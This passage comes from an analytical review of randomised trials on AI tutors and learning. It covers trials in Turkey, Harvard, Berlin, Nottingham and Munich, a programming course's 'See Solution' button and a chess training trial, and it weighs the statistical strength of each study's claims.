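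The control arm's scores were low, so modest differences in marks became large percentages. The table converts the results to marks out of 100.

| Arm | Practice score | Exam score, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 (+13.7) | 26.7 (−5.4) |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 (+36.1) | 31.7 (−0.4) |

The first row gives plain averages. The other two add the estimated effect of each tutor, adjusted for pupils' previous grades, session, grade level, teacher and grader.

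Pupils with the guarded tutor still missed over a third of the practice marks, although their tutor had the solution to every problem. The open chatbot lowered the average pupil's score on the four-problem exam by about a fifth of one problem. The problems were hard, and some came from university entrance exams. The same pupils had averaged 82 out of 100 in their previous year's grades. The exam loss of about 0.2 SD would move an average pupil down to roughly the 42nd percentile of the control arm, a noticeable but moderate drop.

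The size of the loss is also uncertain. Based on the standard error, it could be anywhere between about 1 and 10 marks. The researchers' preregistered analysis, a plain comparison of averages, gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11%. The 17% comes from the adjusted model. Adjustment is reasonable in a trial that assigns whole classes, since one class may have had stronger pupils or a better teacher. Other versions of the model gave losses between 4.1 and 6.9 marks. Every version found a statistically significant loss, so it is much more certain that marks fell than how far they fell.

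These figures cover one practice period and the exam right after it. Nobody tested the pupils months later, so the trial can't show whether such losses build up over a year or disappear once pupils revise.

A teacher judging by practice marks would also have misjudged who was catching up. With the open chatbot, pupils whose previous grades were below the median gained about 18 marks in practice, compared with 10 for the rest. Both tutors narrowed the spread of practice scores within a class, but neither had a detectable effect on the spread of exam scores.

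### Why pupils did worse after using the open chatbot

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong in 2023. Bastani and colleagues gave the open chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, with the message "What is the answer?", the most common request from pupils. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It used the wrong method in 42% of its replies, and the right method with faulty arithmetic in 8%. The exam loss therefore has two plausible explanations. The chatbot's mistakes may have taught pupils the wrong method, or pupils may have missed the practice by letting the chatbot solve the problems for them, which the researchers call using it as a "crutch".

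If pupils had learned wrong methods from the chatbot, they should have lost the most marks on exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the chatbot's rate of wrong methods, its benefit to practice scores fell by about 4.5 marks, but the corresponding drop on the matching exam problem was only 0.3 marks, well within chance. Arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although pupils who read the solutions should have caught the arithmetic mistakes more easily. The researchers conclude that pupils were mostly copying.

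That is probably right, but the test doesn't rule out errors as a contributing cause. The same model estimates an exam loss of 3.5 marks on problems that the chatbot always solved correctly, but this figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Combined with the average error rates, the estimates imply that errors accounted for roughly a third of the loss, though none of these figures is precise enough to give much confidence in that share.

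The message logs support the crutch explanation. In the first session, 38% of pupils' opening messages to the open chatbot simply repeated the problem and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, repeating the problem had fallen to 26% and asking for the answer had risen to 36%. With the guarded tutor, repeating the problem fell from 31% of opening messages to 13%, and by the fourth session the most common opening was a proposed answer (24%), followed by a stock request for help working out the problem (22%). Pupils using the guarded tutor sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer with it than pupils spent with the open chatbot, where the average was 15.5 minutes.

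Some of this difference follows from the design, since pupils had little reason to ask for answers from a tutor that refused to give them. A proposed answer also doesn't always reflect reasoning, though the researchers count it as a sign of real engagement. The guarded tutor had instructions to say whether an answer was right, so a pupil could also use it to check guesses.

Pupils did not notice the effect on their learning. In a survey after each exam, those who had used the open chatbot rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control arm did, although they had scored lower. Those with the guarded tutor rated their exam performance higher than the control arm did, although the scores were practically equal. The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have AI help. Compared with the control arm, pupils offered about 2.2 minutes more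 after using the open chatbot and 3.7 minutes more after using the guarded one. These results weaken the argument that students should choose their own level of help, because it assumes they can tell when help is harming their learning. But the guarded tutor didn't correct pupils' judgement either, and it made them overconfident about their exam performance.

### Did the guardrails improve learning?

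The 127% gain with the guarded tutor measures how pupils performed while they were using it. In the exam, those pupils scored 0.4 marks below pupils who had no AI. The margin of error runs from about 3 marks below to 2 marks above, so the tutor may have helped or harmed slightly, but an effect much larger than 0.1 SD in either direction is unlikely. People still often cite the trial as proof that guardrails make AI tutors effective, and Edutopia, for example, uses the 127% gain to support its case for guarded tutors.

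Some accounts describe the guarded tutor's results correctly. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported in 2024 that pupils who practised on their own matched the guarded group's test scores. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a pilot of a campus tutor, warns against treating the guarded group's results as evidence of a gain in unassisted performance.

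The guarded tutor clearly beat the open chatbot, by about 5 marks in the adjusted model and 2.8 in the plain comparison. This is the result that matters for a school that has already decided to give pupils a chatbot. The control arm is more relevant to a school that is still deciding. Pupils in that arm had a textbook and learned as much as pupils with a laptop, GPT-4 and a set of teacher-written notes for every problem.

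The lack of a gain is surprising because the conditions suited the tutor. Teachers had written its notes for problems that closely matched the exam, staff kept pupils on task, and practice scores more than doubled. One possible reason is that the tutor could supply the next step and confirm the final answer, so a pupil could reach the solution without working out how to begin. Another is that the control pupils also learned from struggling with their textbooks, even when they got the problems wrong. The researchers did not test either idea. Dolan reports their view that more advanced tutors could produce real gains, and a later trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found a gain.

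### Two changes in one prompt

The trial also can't show which part of the guarded tutor prevented the loss. Unlike the open chatbot, the guarded tutor withheld the solution from pupils, and its prompt gave the model the solution and teachers' knowledge of common mistakes. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers would have needed four versions of the tutor, but they tested two.

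| | Tutor may give the solution | Tutor must withhold the solution |
|---|---|---|
| **No teacher notes** | Tested (open chatbot) | Not tested |
| **Teacher notes with the correct solution** | Not tested | Tested (guarded tutor) |

Summaries often leave out the notes. In their review of earlier work, for example, Ahtisham and colleagues credit only a version "prompted to give hints rather than answers" with largely removing the harm.

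For the practice scores, the teachers' notes seem to have mattered more than withholding answers. Bastani and colleagues say that the gap between the two tutors illustrates the benefit of teachers' input, and their error analysis supports this. On problems that the open chatbot always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 marks, against 34 for the guarded tutor. The overall gap between the open chatbot's 48% gain and the guarded tutor's 127% therefore arose mainly because the open chatbot was wrong half the time, while the guarded tutor had been given the answers.

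The chatbot's errors during practice had little detectable effect on the matching exam problems, which suggests that correct solutions alone would not have prevented most of the drop in exam scores. Withholding answers, or requiring pupils to show their work first, probably did more to prevent it. But this is an inference from imprecise estimates, and a chatbot that had the teachers' notes and was allowed to share them might have done better than it implies.

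Other experiments show that people can learn from complete solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a study of 274 adults. Those who received ChatGPT's worked solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. University students with unrestricted AI also learned more than those without it in two studies, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

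Giving the tutor a teacher's solution matters less now, because current leading models rarely get school mathematics wrong, though notes on common mistakes may still help. An open chatbot today would probably raise practice scores nearly as much as the guarded tutor did in 2023. If pupils still copied from it, the exam loss could persist despite much better homework, and teachers would have less warning.

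### The Harvard physics trial

Advocates of well-designed tutors often cite the Turkish trial alongside one at Harvard, in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from a good class. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran the Harvard trial in an introductory physics course and published it in 2025. The course used active learning, in which students work on problems with their peers and get feedback from the lecturer. In the first week, half the students had a lesson with the AI tutor at home while the others had one in class, and the groups swapped in the second week. Students took a test before and after each lesson.

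The median score rose from 2.75 before the lesson to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. These are gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points, so Kestin and colleagues describe the learning gain with the tutor as more than double. A re-analysis of their public data, posted under the trial's own title as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), instead compares each student's result with that student's own starting score. Measured this way, the median gain was about 30% larger with the tutor. After adjusting for starting scores in a model, final scores were about 20% higher with the tutor, with a range of 12% to 26%. Only 122 of the 194 students had results from both lessons, and among those the advantage was about 16%. The tutor had an advantage in each of these analyses, though "more than double" is a generous description of it.

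The Harvard tutor had pedagogical guardrails. According to KQED, it went one step at a time, did not give a full solution in a single message, and encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. It also had the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. The Substack writer garyliang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, adds that the tutor's prompts contained step-by-step answers. This trial, too, therefore combined withheld solutions with better information. It had no open chatbot for comparison, so we don't know whether an unguarded model with the same lesson materials would have done worse, equally well or better.

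In the comparison with a class, students also used the tutor alone and at their own pace, while the class moved together. Contractor and Reyes point out that such a trial compares AI with another form of teaching rather than with the absence of AI, and that letting students choose how long to spend mixes the effect of the tutor with the effect of study time. The Turkish control arm is a better guide to whether a tutor adds anything to ordinary practice.

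The tutors were also used at different stages of learning. In Turkey, a teacher explained the topic first, and pupils then used the AI when they were supposed to practise on their own. At Harvard, the tutor did the explaining. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports the researchers' view that AI is most useful as a first substantial introduction to difficult material, which leaves class time for advanced problem-solving and group work. A clear explanation carries little risk for a student who is new to an idea, but during practice it can replace the work the pupil is supposed to do.

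The Harvard tutor was also less strict, since it delayed the answer and then gave it, while the Turkish tutor's prompt banned the full solution in all circumstances. Harvard students still learned more with the tutor than in a well-taught class, so a tutor can teach effectively without an absolute ban on answers, at least when motivated undergraduates are learning new material.

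## The Berlin trial in which open access beat delayed access

The Turkish and Harvard tutors had limits on what they could tell a student, while Fischer and colleagues tested a limit on when students could use a tutor. They gave some university students an AI tutor from the start of a study session and made others read alone for ten minutes first. Before collecting any data, they registered a prediction that the second group would learn more, but the group with access from the start scored higher.

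### Twenty-five minutes with a textbook

The trial took place in February 2025 in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, with 334 students from many subjects. Everyone first studied a five-page excerpt from an economics textbook and took a 25-question multiple-choice test, which gave a baseline score. They then had 25 minutes to study another seven pages for a second test of the same length. A control group of 112 had only the text. Another 102 students had the text and an AI tutor for the full 25 minutes. The remaining 120 had only the text for the first ten minutes, then the text and the tutor for the last 15.

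The tutor, from the commercial learning platform acemate, ran on GPT-4 and used retrieval to base its replies on the textbook. Students could ask it anything, and Fischer and colleagues describe no rule against giving answers. Nobody could take notes, open other websites or see the text or tutor during the test. The researchers excluded two further students who had kept the tutor or the text open in the background. Each correct answer earned €0.25.

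There were plausible reasons to delay access. Many students enjoy chatting more than reading, so with free access they might turn to the tutor too soon. Doing some reading first should also help them ask better questions and understand the replies.

### A gap on the edge of significance

Continuous access raised test scores by 0.34 SD over the textbook alone, after adjustment for baseline scores and students' backgrounds. Delayed access raised them by 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD (p = 0.066). If timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in fifteen.

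That misses the usual 5% threshold, and Fischer and colleagues call the gap marginally significant in the body of the paper. In their abstract, however, they write that unrestricted access "significantly outperforms" restricted access. 190researchblog's summary of the trial, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, repeats the 0.21 without the p-value. One tutor group differed significantly from the control group and the other did not, but that doesn't show that the two tutor groups differed from each other.

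Judging from the p-value, the gap plausibly lies between roughly zero and 0.4 SD in favour of continuous access. The trial is therefore better evidence that the delay failed to help than that it did harm. It gives universities no reason to make students read before they can open the tutor, but the harm from doing so could be close to zero.

### Gradual questions and sudden bursts

According to the logs, students with continuous access started by reading, for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, compared with 11.2 minutes in the delayed group. The two groups asked similar numbers of questions in total (6.1 and 7.0), but the delayed group had only 15 minutes with the tutor, so it asked about twice as many per minute. The delayed group asked questions most often as soon as the tutor appeared and less often after that, while the other group asked more often as the session went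 on.

Fischer and colleagues think the delayed group scored lower because students stored up points of confusion and then raised them all at once, which disrupted their study, while students with continuous access could clear up a difficulty when they met it and go back to the text.

The logs are consistent with this account but don't establish all of it. The researchers assigned access at random, so the delay caused the burst of questions. They did not test whether the burst lowered scores, and the delayed group also had less time to use what the tutor told them, which could also explain the difference. The paper's title says that tutoring helped "without crowding out reading effort", but the researchers measured reading time only up to the first question. Nobody knows how students divided their attention between the text and the chat after that.

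The students' questions also don't quite fit the account. A model sorted them by purpose, and the continuous group made about 7 percentage points more requests for summaries, simplified explanations and flashcards, and asked about 8 points fewer conceptual questions, though both differences were borderline. Asking for a summary of an assigned text is close to the shortcut that the delay was meant to prevent, yet the group that did more of it scored at least as well.

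Students favoured a delay. After the test, the control group recommended reading for about 17 minutes before using a tutor, and the two tutor groups recommended about 15.5. Students with delayed access enjoyed preparing for the test more than the control group, by 0.31 SD. Both tutor groups were about 0.2 SD more confident about their results, although only one had clearly improved. As in the Turkish trial, students were poor judges of which arrangement taught them most.

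### Who gained from the tutor

The tutor barely raised scores among students who wanted to avoid boredom during the experiment, but raised them by 0.50 SD among those who cared less about it. This was the clearest difference between groups. Students who seldom procrastinated gained 0.35 SD, compared with 0.13 for those who often did. Students with low baseline scores gained 0.35 SD, compared with 0.18 for the rest.

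Only the difference for boredom was itself statistically significant. In the abstract, Fischer and colleagues nevertheless say that students with low baseline knowledge and students with strong self-regulation benefit most. They are more careful in a footnote, where they call these comparisons suggestive because the groups were small and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The comparisons also combine the two tutor groups, so they concern who gained from having a tutor at all. A designer considering a delay can't learn from the published figures whether it would protect easily distracted students, even if it held back the others.

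### Why an open tutor could help in Berlin and harm in Turkey

Unrestricted access raised unassisted scores in Berlin, while the open chatbot in the Turkish trial lowered them. These results don't contradict each other, because the researchers varied different things. The two Berlin tutor groups differed only in when they could use the tutor. Neither group's tutor withheld answers, so the trial did not test a pedagogical guardrail.

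The Berlin tutor also had better information than the Turkish open chatbot, which got about half of its problems wrong. The Berlin tutor could look up passages in a clear, well-established textbook, and students could check its replies against the same pages, which they had beside the chat.

The biggest difference was probably the task. Turkish pupils were given graded practice problems that the chatbot could solve. Berlin students had nothing to hand in and did not know the test questions, so they could not ask the tutor for the answers. They could ask for a summary or an explanation, but they still had to read and remember it. A delay might work better with a problem set, where it could make students try each problem before the AI solves it.

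The Berlin students were also adults who worked in a single supervised session and took the test immediately. The trial therefore provides no evidence of what they remembered later, or of what happens when a student has the same tutor at home for a whole semester.

### A wide spread of results

Results vary between trials, as a wider comparison by Contractor and Reyes shows. They published it in July 2026, alongside an experiment of their own, and revised it in October. They included only randomised trials that gave some students AI, gave others none, and then tested everyone without it. Fourteen trials qualified, including the Berlin and Turkish ones. On average, AI raised unassisted scores by 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

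This average combines open chatbots with guarded tutors, and learners as different as ten-year-olds and hospital interns. It suggests that AI more often helps than harms in such trials, but a school can't use it to choose between an open and a guarded tutor. The most useful trials for that choice are the five that tested an open version alongside one with some added limit or guidance. The figures are effects on unassisted test scores compared with no AI, in standard deviations (SD).

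| Trial | Open version | Version with a limit or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkish high school | −0.19 | −0.01 (hints, with teachers' notes) |
| Economics, Berlin | 0.34 | 0.13 (ten-minute delay) |
| Esperanto, University of Nottingham | 0.04 | −0.12 (written advice on using ChatGPT) |
| Java programming, Technical University of Munich | −0.01 | −0.07 (tutor designed to guide students) |
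| Construction engineering, 95 undergraduates | 0.09 | 0.86 (structured sequence of prompts) |

The added structure did better in two trials and worse in three, though the difference in Munich was tiny. The structures also have little in common, and the engineering result, by far the largest, comes from a small trial.

The Nottingham study, *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), is the largest of the university trials in the table, with 572 students. Students received a 15-minute written lesson in Esperanto, a constructed language that few of them would have known, and then had about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could search the web but not use AI, another had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT with advice to ask for examples and follow-up explanations instead of just answers. The students then took a 15-question test without any aids.

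Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2024) predicted in their preregistered plan, *AI in the Classroom*, that guided students would do better than the control group and unguided students would do worse, but neither happened. Like the Berlin researchers, they had expected structure to help more than it did. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, but their test scores were no lower on average. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from the guided version, as the researchers had also predicted, while effects for men and for students with lower grades were weaker and sometimes negative.

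The medical and dental trials had larger gains. In a Chinese trial with 110 medical students, those who reviewed orthopaedics for a week with ChatGPT scored 0.40 SD higher than those who used ordinary internet resources. Dental students at Wuhan University who had ChatGPT as well as instructional videos scored 0.67 SD higher on a practical skills test than those who had only the videos. In Cyprus, 70 dental students took an unannounced test after an assignment on radiation biology, and those who had used ChatGPT for it scored 0.52 SD higher than those who had searched the literature.

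These gains deserve some caution. The Cyprus test had only ten questions, and the two Chinese trials ran for a week, in which students with a chatbot may simply have studied more. A fourth medical trial, with 77 interns in paediatric cardiology, found almost no difference (−0.07 SD), but both groups scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### Replacing effort and adding to it

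One explanation for such mixed results is that students use the same chatbot in different ways. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, distinguish AI that replaces a learner's effort from AI that adds to it. A student who asks for the solution to an exercise skips the work of solving it, while one who asks what a function does gets help but still has to solve the exercise.

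The researchers divide learning into the number of topics a student covers and how well the student understands each one. An AI tutor that replaces the student's effort should let them cover more topics but understand them less well, while one that adds to their effort should improve understanding but take time. Total learning could rise or fall, depending on how much time the student has.

Lehmann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments with German university students, nearly all new to the programming language Python. Students had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and took a 20-question test before and after. Half could use ChatGPT during the lessons. Access to it had no significant effect on overall learning in either experiment. Contractor and Reyes list the results in their comparison as gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD, but these figures match the unadjusted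 differences in final scores, and the ChatGPT groups had started slightly ahead. Adjusting for starting scores and background shrinks the gains to roughly 0.1 and 0.2 SD.

The two experiments differed because the laboratory's computers unintentionally blocked copying and pasting in the first. The researchers enabled it in the second, and students each made about three more requests for solutions than in the first, but no more for explanations. Students made 42% of these solution requests before attempting the exercise. Compared with ChatGPT users in the first experiment, they completed 1.7 more exercises but got 1.4 fewer test questions right than their progress would predict, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

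This suggests that tutors could block pasting, a milder limit than refusing to give solutions. A determined student could still get the answer, but would have to type out the question and copy the code by hand. The evidence that blocking pasting improves understanding is weaker than the evidence that it changes behaviour. Lehmann and colleagues estimated understanding by comparing students who had completed the same number of exercises. A student who reached the eighteenth exercise by pasting was probably less able than one who got there by doing the work, so some of the apparent loss may reflect that difference in ability. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

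They also studied 113 students on two Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023, measuring how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's code for the same question. Students who submitted more ChatGPT-like code got lower marks on later questions. The pattern held when the researchers used ChatGPT outages, which students could not control, to isolate the effect of its availability. However, the estimated size is hard to believe. One fully ChatGPT-like answer would lower the mark on every later question by 6 percentage points, so ten would lower it by 60. The later marks also came from unsupervised homework, so they don't cleanly measure unassisted performance.

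The laboratory results differ from Berlin's on who benefited. Students who scored above the median on the first Python test gained significantly more from ChatGPT than those below it, whose overall learning hardly changed. In Berlin, students with low baseline scores seemed to gain more, though the difference was small enough to be chance. If the contrast is real, the Python exercises may explain it, since a beginner who was stuck could have ChatGPT solve them, while a beginner in Berlin could only ask for help with the text.

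### How much of the spread this explains

The distinction accounts fairly well for the contrast between Berlin and Turkey. Trials that steered students towards one kind of use also support it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI but pushed some learners to do more of the thinking, for example through a tutoring prompt, written guidance or compulsory note-taking. Unassisted scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them, but not in the Munich and Nottingham trials.

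Their own experiment shows that AI access does not always harm learning when students have work to hand in. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some students with ChatGPT had it write the whole essay, but the ChatGPT group still scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test straight afterwards. Some of this initial advantage may come from cheating, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Excluding rule-breakers reduced it to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them. On a second test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the advantage was 0.21 SD, which was borderline (p = 0.068).

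The way students used ChatGPT may explain why the average was positive. Chat logs show that 61% of those who used it only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work. A week later, the first group was 0.24 SD ahead of students without AI and the second was 0.24 SD behind, but the second group had just seven students and its deficit was well within chance. The 27% who did both scored highest on the first test, at 0.58 SD above the control group. If having ChatGPT do some of the work were always harmful, these students should have done worse than those who only worked with it.

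The categories are also less reliable than they sound. In the July 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes, 32% of users were in the group that had AI do the work. For the October version, a research assistant read the conversations and put seven students in that group, while a language model put 18 there based on the same conversations. This disagreement makes it hard to test a theory that depends on how students use a chatbot.

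The Nottingham trial is a more serious problem for the distinction. Students who pasted practice questions into ChatGPT did worse on the test, as the distinction predicts. But although the written advice reduced pasting, according to Contractor and Reyes, test scores did not rise. As with StudyChat, weaker students may have delegated more, in which case persuading them to stop would not make them score like stronger students.

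In other trials, AI seems to have done much of the students' work without setting back their learning. The Munich students who used either ordinary ChatGPT or the guided tutor did better on a 90-minute programming exercise than those without AI, and then about the same on a knowledge test. In another trial, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 used a code generator over ten sessions. They far outperformed the control group during training, by 1.67 SD, and scored about the same immediately afterwards without the generator. Letting AI replace some of their effort apparently did these students little harm, perhaps because they had enough other practice or learned something from reading the code.

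The distinction also doesn't explain why continuous access beat delayed access in Berlin, if it really did. The tutor seems to have added to students' reading in both groups, and the group that had to put in more effort alone did no better.

Fixed study time may also make AI look better in laboratories than it is at home. Contractor and Reyes caution that their students had few other ways to spend the 35 minutes, so those who saved time on writing spent more time reading and searching. The Berlin students also had to stay for the full 25 minutes. A student working at home can get the answer and stop studying.

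## A programming course that let students switch guardrails off

In the earlier trials, researchers decided what a tutor would withhold and when students could use it, but Kapoor and colleagues left part of that decision to the students. In September and October 2024, they gave a large introductory programming course a tutor that offered only hints unless students clicked a "See Solution" button, which produced finished code.

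Kapoor and colleagues' argument for the button starts from the fact that students can leave the tutor, and a pedagogical guardrail affects only those who stay. The physics instructor whose students had an open model two browser tabs away concluded, in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, that a ban on AI outside class is "not a policy; it is a wish". Kapoor and colleagues worry that students who tire of hints will turn to ChatGPT, where their teachers can't see what they do, whereas the course tool records each use of the button.

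StudyChat's designers left their chatbot open for a similar reason, but a button gives teachers a clearer record. In an open chatbot's log, someone has to judge from the wording of each message whether the student wanted a finished solution. A click on "See Solution" leaves little doubt that the student asked for one, though it doesn't show why.

Kapoor and colleagues also point out that human teaching assistants can be less strict than AI tutors with guardrails. In earlier research they cite, teaching assistants in programming courses often gave students solutions, and some admitted doing so when the queue was long.

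### How the lab worked

The course, at a public research university in Australasia, had 1,034 students, and 885 of them submitted code for at least one of three tasks in C. The first was the prime-number function. The second was to repair a function that checks whether a list contains any value twice. The third was to repair a function that adds up the values around one cell of a grid but fails when the cell is on the edge. At least 850 students solved each task. Running the tutor on GPT-4o for nine days cost $53.

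The hints could give away a good deal even without code. When one student asked for the prime-number function, the tutor refused, but two questions later it had described the loop, its upper limit and what the function should return in each case.

Besides lifting the rule about code, the button switched students to a model that wrote solutions and had the problem statement. Kapoor and colleagues withheld the statement from the model that wrote hints because they wanted students to practise describing a problem. Some students may therefore have clicked because the hint model lacked the problem statement. Only 6% of students disagreed that its replies were correct or helpful, so this probably doesn't explain most of the clicks.

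### Who pressed the button

Half the students (440) used the button on at least one task. Of these, 160 used it on one task, 158 on two and 122 (14% of the class) on all three. On the prime-number and grid tasks, 39% and 38% of students asked for the solution, compared with 17% on the repeated-values task. A hint was probably enough for most students on the repeated-values task, because the function only needed its inner loop to start one position later.

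Kapoor and colleagues divided the class into quartiles by average mark on three supervised pen-and-paper exams.

| Exam quartile (marks out of 100) | Never used the button | One task | Two tasks | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (7 to 59) | 48% | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| Second (59 to 75) | 46% | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Third (75 to 86) | 49% | 18% | 21% | 12% |
| Highest (86 to 99) | 58% | 18% | 15% | 9% |

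Students in the lowest quartile were about twice as likely as those in the highest to use the button every time, but nearly half of the lowest quartile never used it. Exam averages were similar for students who never clicked (73), clicked on one task (72) or clicked on two (73), but those who clicked on all three averaged 66. The differences among the four groups were statistically significant (p = 0.002).

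Weaker students also requested solutions later. The lowest quartile made 52% of its solution requests on the day of the deadline, compared with 8% for the highest quartile. But the lowest quartile also made 52% of its code submissions that day, so these students were asking for solutions late because they were working late. Whether students used the solution button at all did not depend significantly on when they started. For almost every starting day, including the last, about half of the students who started that day used it at some point. The main exception was the first full day, when 35% of the 54 students who started went on to use it.

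### The reasons students gave

After the tasks, 839 students explained in writing why they had or hadn't used the button. One researcher grouped the answers into themes but did not count how often each occurred.

Most of those who refused said they wanted to learn by solving the problems themselves. Others found the hints sufficient. Some had moral objections even though the instructors had allowed the button, and one said using it "felt a bit like cheating".

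Students who used the button said most often that they were stuck or wanted to check their work. One used the answer to "work backwards". Another looked up how to handle the edges of the grid but had not needed the button for the first two tasks. A student submitting late had no time left to debug. Some said they were curious, and a few blamed a lack of self-control. "I honestly just got lazy," one wrote, and another asked the instructors not to "give us the option to be lazy".

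The logs support the claim about checking for only a small group. Of the 440 users, 37 had passed every test on at least one task before they first asked for its solution. Students had reason to present themselves well, because the written answer counted towards the lab and the instructors had shown them the question in advance. The explanations are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one was.

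Students repeatedly mentioned time pressure, but those who started on the last day were no more likely to click than most others. The starting date is a poor measure of pressure, though, because a student who starts five days early may still have only half an hour to spare.

### What the study can and can't show

The 50% figure comes from a lab in which instructors encouraged students to try the button. They demonstrated it in class, told students they were welcome to use the generated code, and said they would later ask how useful it had been. The first task also had students start by requesting the code, which the guarded mode would refuse to give and the button would then offer. The three tasks together counted for 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little to gain from copying, but also little reason to spend much time on the tasks.

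Later papers tend to leave out these conditions. *TutorTrace* (2026), which presents a dataset on students programming with AI, cites the study as evidence that students bypass limits when they can. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it to show that students go elsewhere when a tutor only asks questions. But the students were allowed to use the button, the tutor explained things as well as asking questions, and students who pressed the button stayed in the course tool.

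The lower exam marks more likely led to heavy use than resulted from it. Three small tasks in one week could hardly have lowered a three-exam average by seven points. Two of the exams were midterms, and students had probably taken at least one before the lab, which came in the ninth week of a twelve-week course. Kapoor and colleagues also think that struggling students needed more help, but they warn that continued heavy use could harm learning, which a study of one lab can't test.

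### What teachers can see

Because students switch the guardrails off inside the course tool, a teacher can see who asked for a solution, on which task, and whether the student had tried the problem first. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that repeated use over a term could identify students at risk. In this lab, using the button every time would have been a weak signal. Roughly 43 of the 122 students who did so were in the lowest quartile, and contacting all 122 would have reached only about a fifth of that quartile.

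Comparing tasks may be more useful. A teacher who sees that 17% of students wanted the solution to one task and 38% to another can look for what the hints on the harder task lacked.

Students had over a week for the lab and could have used ChatGPT or asked a friend, so the half who never clicked the button may include some who got their answers elsewhere. The study also had no group that couldn't switch the guardrails off, so it can't show that the button kept anyone in the course tool, which was the main reason for offering it. Eastwood and colleagues later measured the use of outside tools directly.

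Keeping students' requests for answers visible to teachers also depends on trust. Only one person asked on the class forum whether using the button would lower their marks, which suggests that students believed the instructors' assurances. If teachers began to treat clicks as a sign of laziness, students who wanted an answer would have a new reason to get it from ChatGPT.

### Respecting students' judgement

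Students used the button selectively, which supports letting them choose. Half never pressed it, and many of the others used it on one or two tasks, often for sensible reasons. A permanent ban would have denied them a model answer even after they had solved the problem. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that instructors could turn the button on for some problems and off for others. They think it is most useful after a student has finished or on practice that carries few marks.

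But some students want a limit because they don't trust themselves. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 54.9% wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. A button that can switch guardrails off at any time doesn't help a student who wants that rule but expects to break it.

Stefanos Poulidis and two researchers from the Turkish study, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, tested a similar button in a randomized chess trial. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the sample was 216 chess-club members, about half of them 18 or younger. They trained at home for 12 weeks on the same app. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that everyone received feedback after playing and automatic alerts that a position contained an important move, but the alerts did not reveal the move. One group also had a button that revealed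 the best move.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that the group with the button improved by 30% and the group without it by 64%. Requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said it made success feel less rewarding. Some of the lost learning may come from less practice, and some from skipping the hard thinking within each game. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the difference persisted in tests weeks later, and that players knew they were relying on the button too much.

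The chess trial provides much stronger evidence than the programming lab of how an optional solution affects learning. It also shows why one week is too short to judge the design, since students who show restraint at first may not keep it up. However, removing the button may work better in chess than in a programming course. A chess player has little reason to consult an outside program during a practice game, while a student with homework due can save hours by opening ChatGPT. The trial shows how the button harms learning among students who would have stayed with a stricter tutor, but Kapoor and colleagues are concerned about those who would have left.

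It is also unclear which students most need the limit. In the chess trial, stronger players were no better protected than beginners. Highly motivated players lost less, but they still lost some. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a different pattern in two high-school physics trials. High achievers benefited more when they could request help, and low achievers benefited more when the system chose problems for them. The two trials were separate and tested different kinds of help, so they are weak grounds for giving the button only to the best students.

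### Delays, budgets and answers that students must earn

A developer could also keep the solution available but make it harder to get. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) applies the assistance dilemma to the effort needed to get help, which can be too little or too much. Hamsa Bastani suggests a 30-second wait or a cap on requests per session, but the chess trial tested neither.

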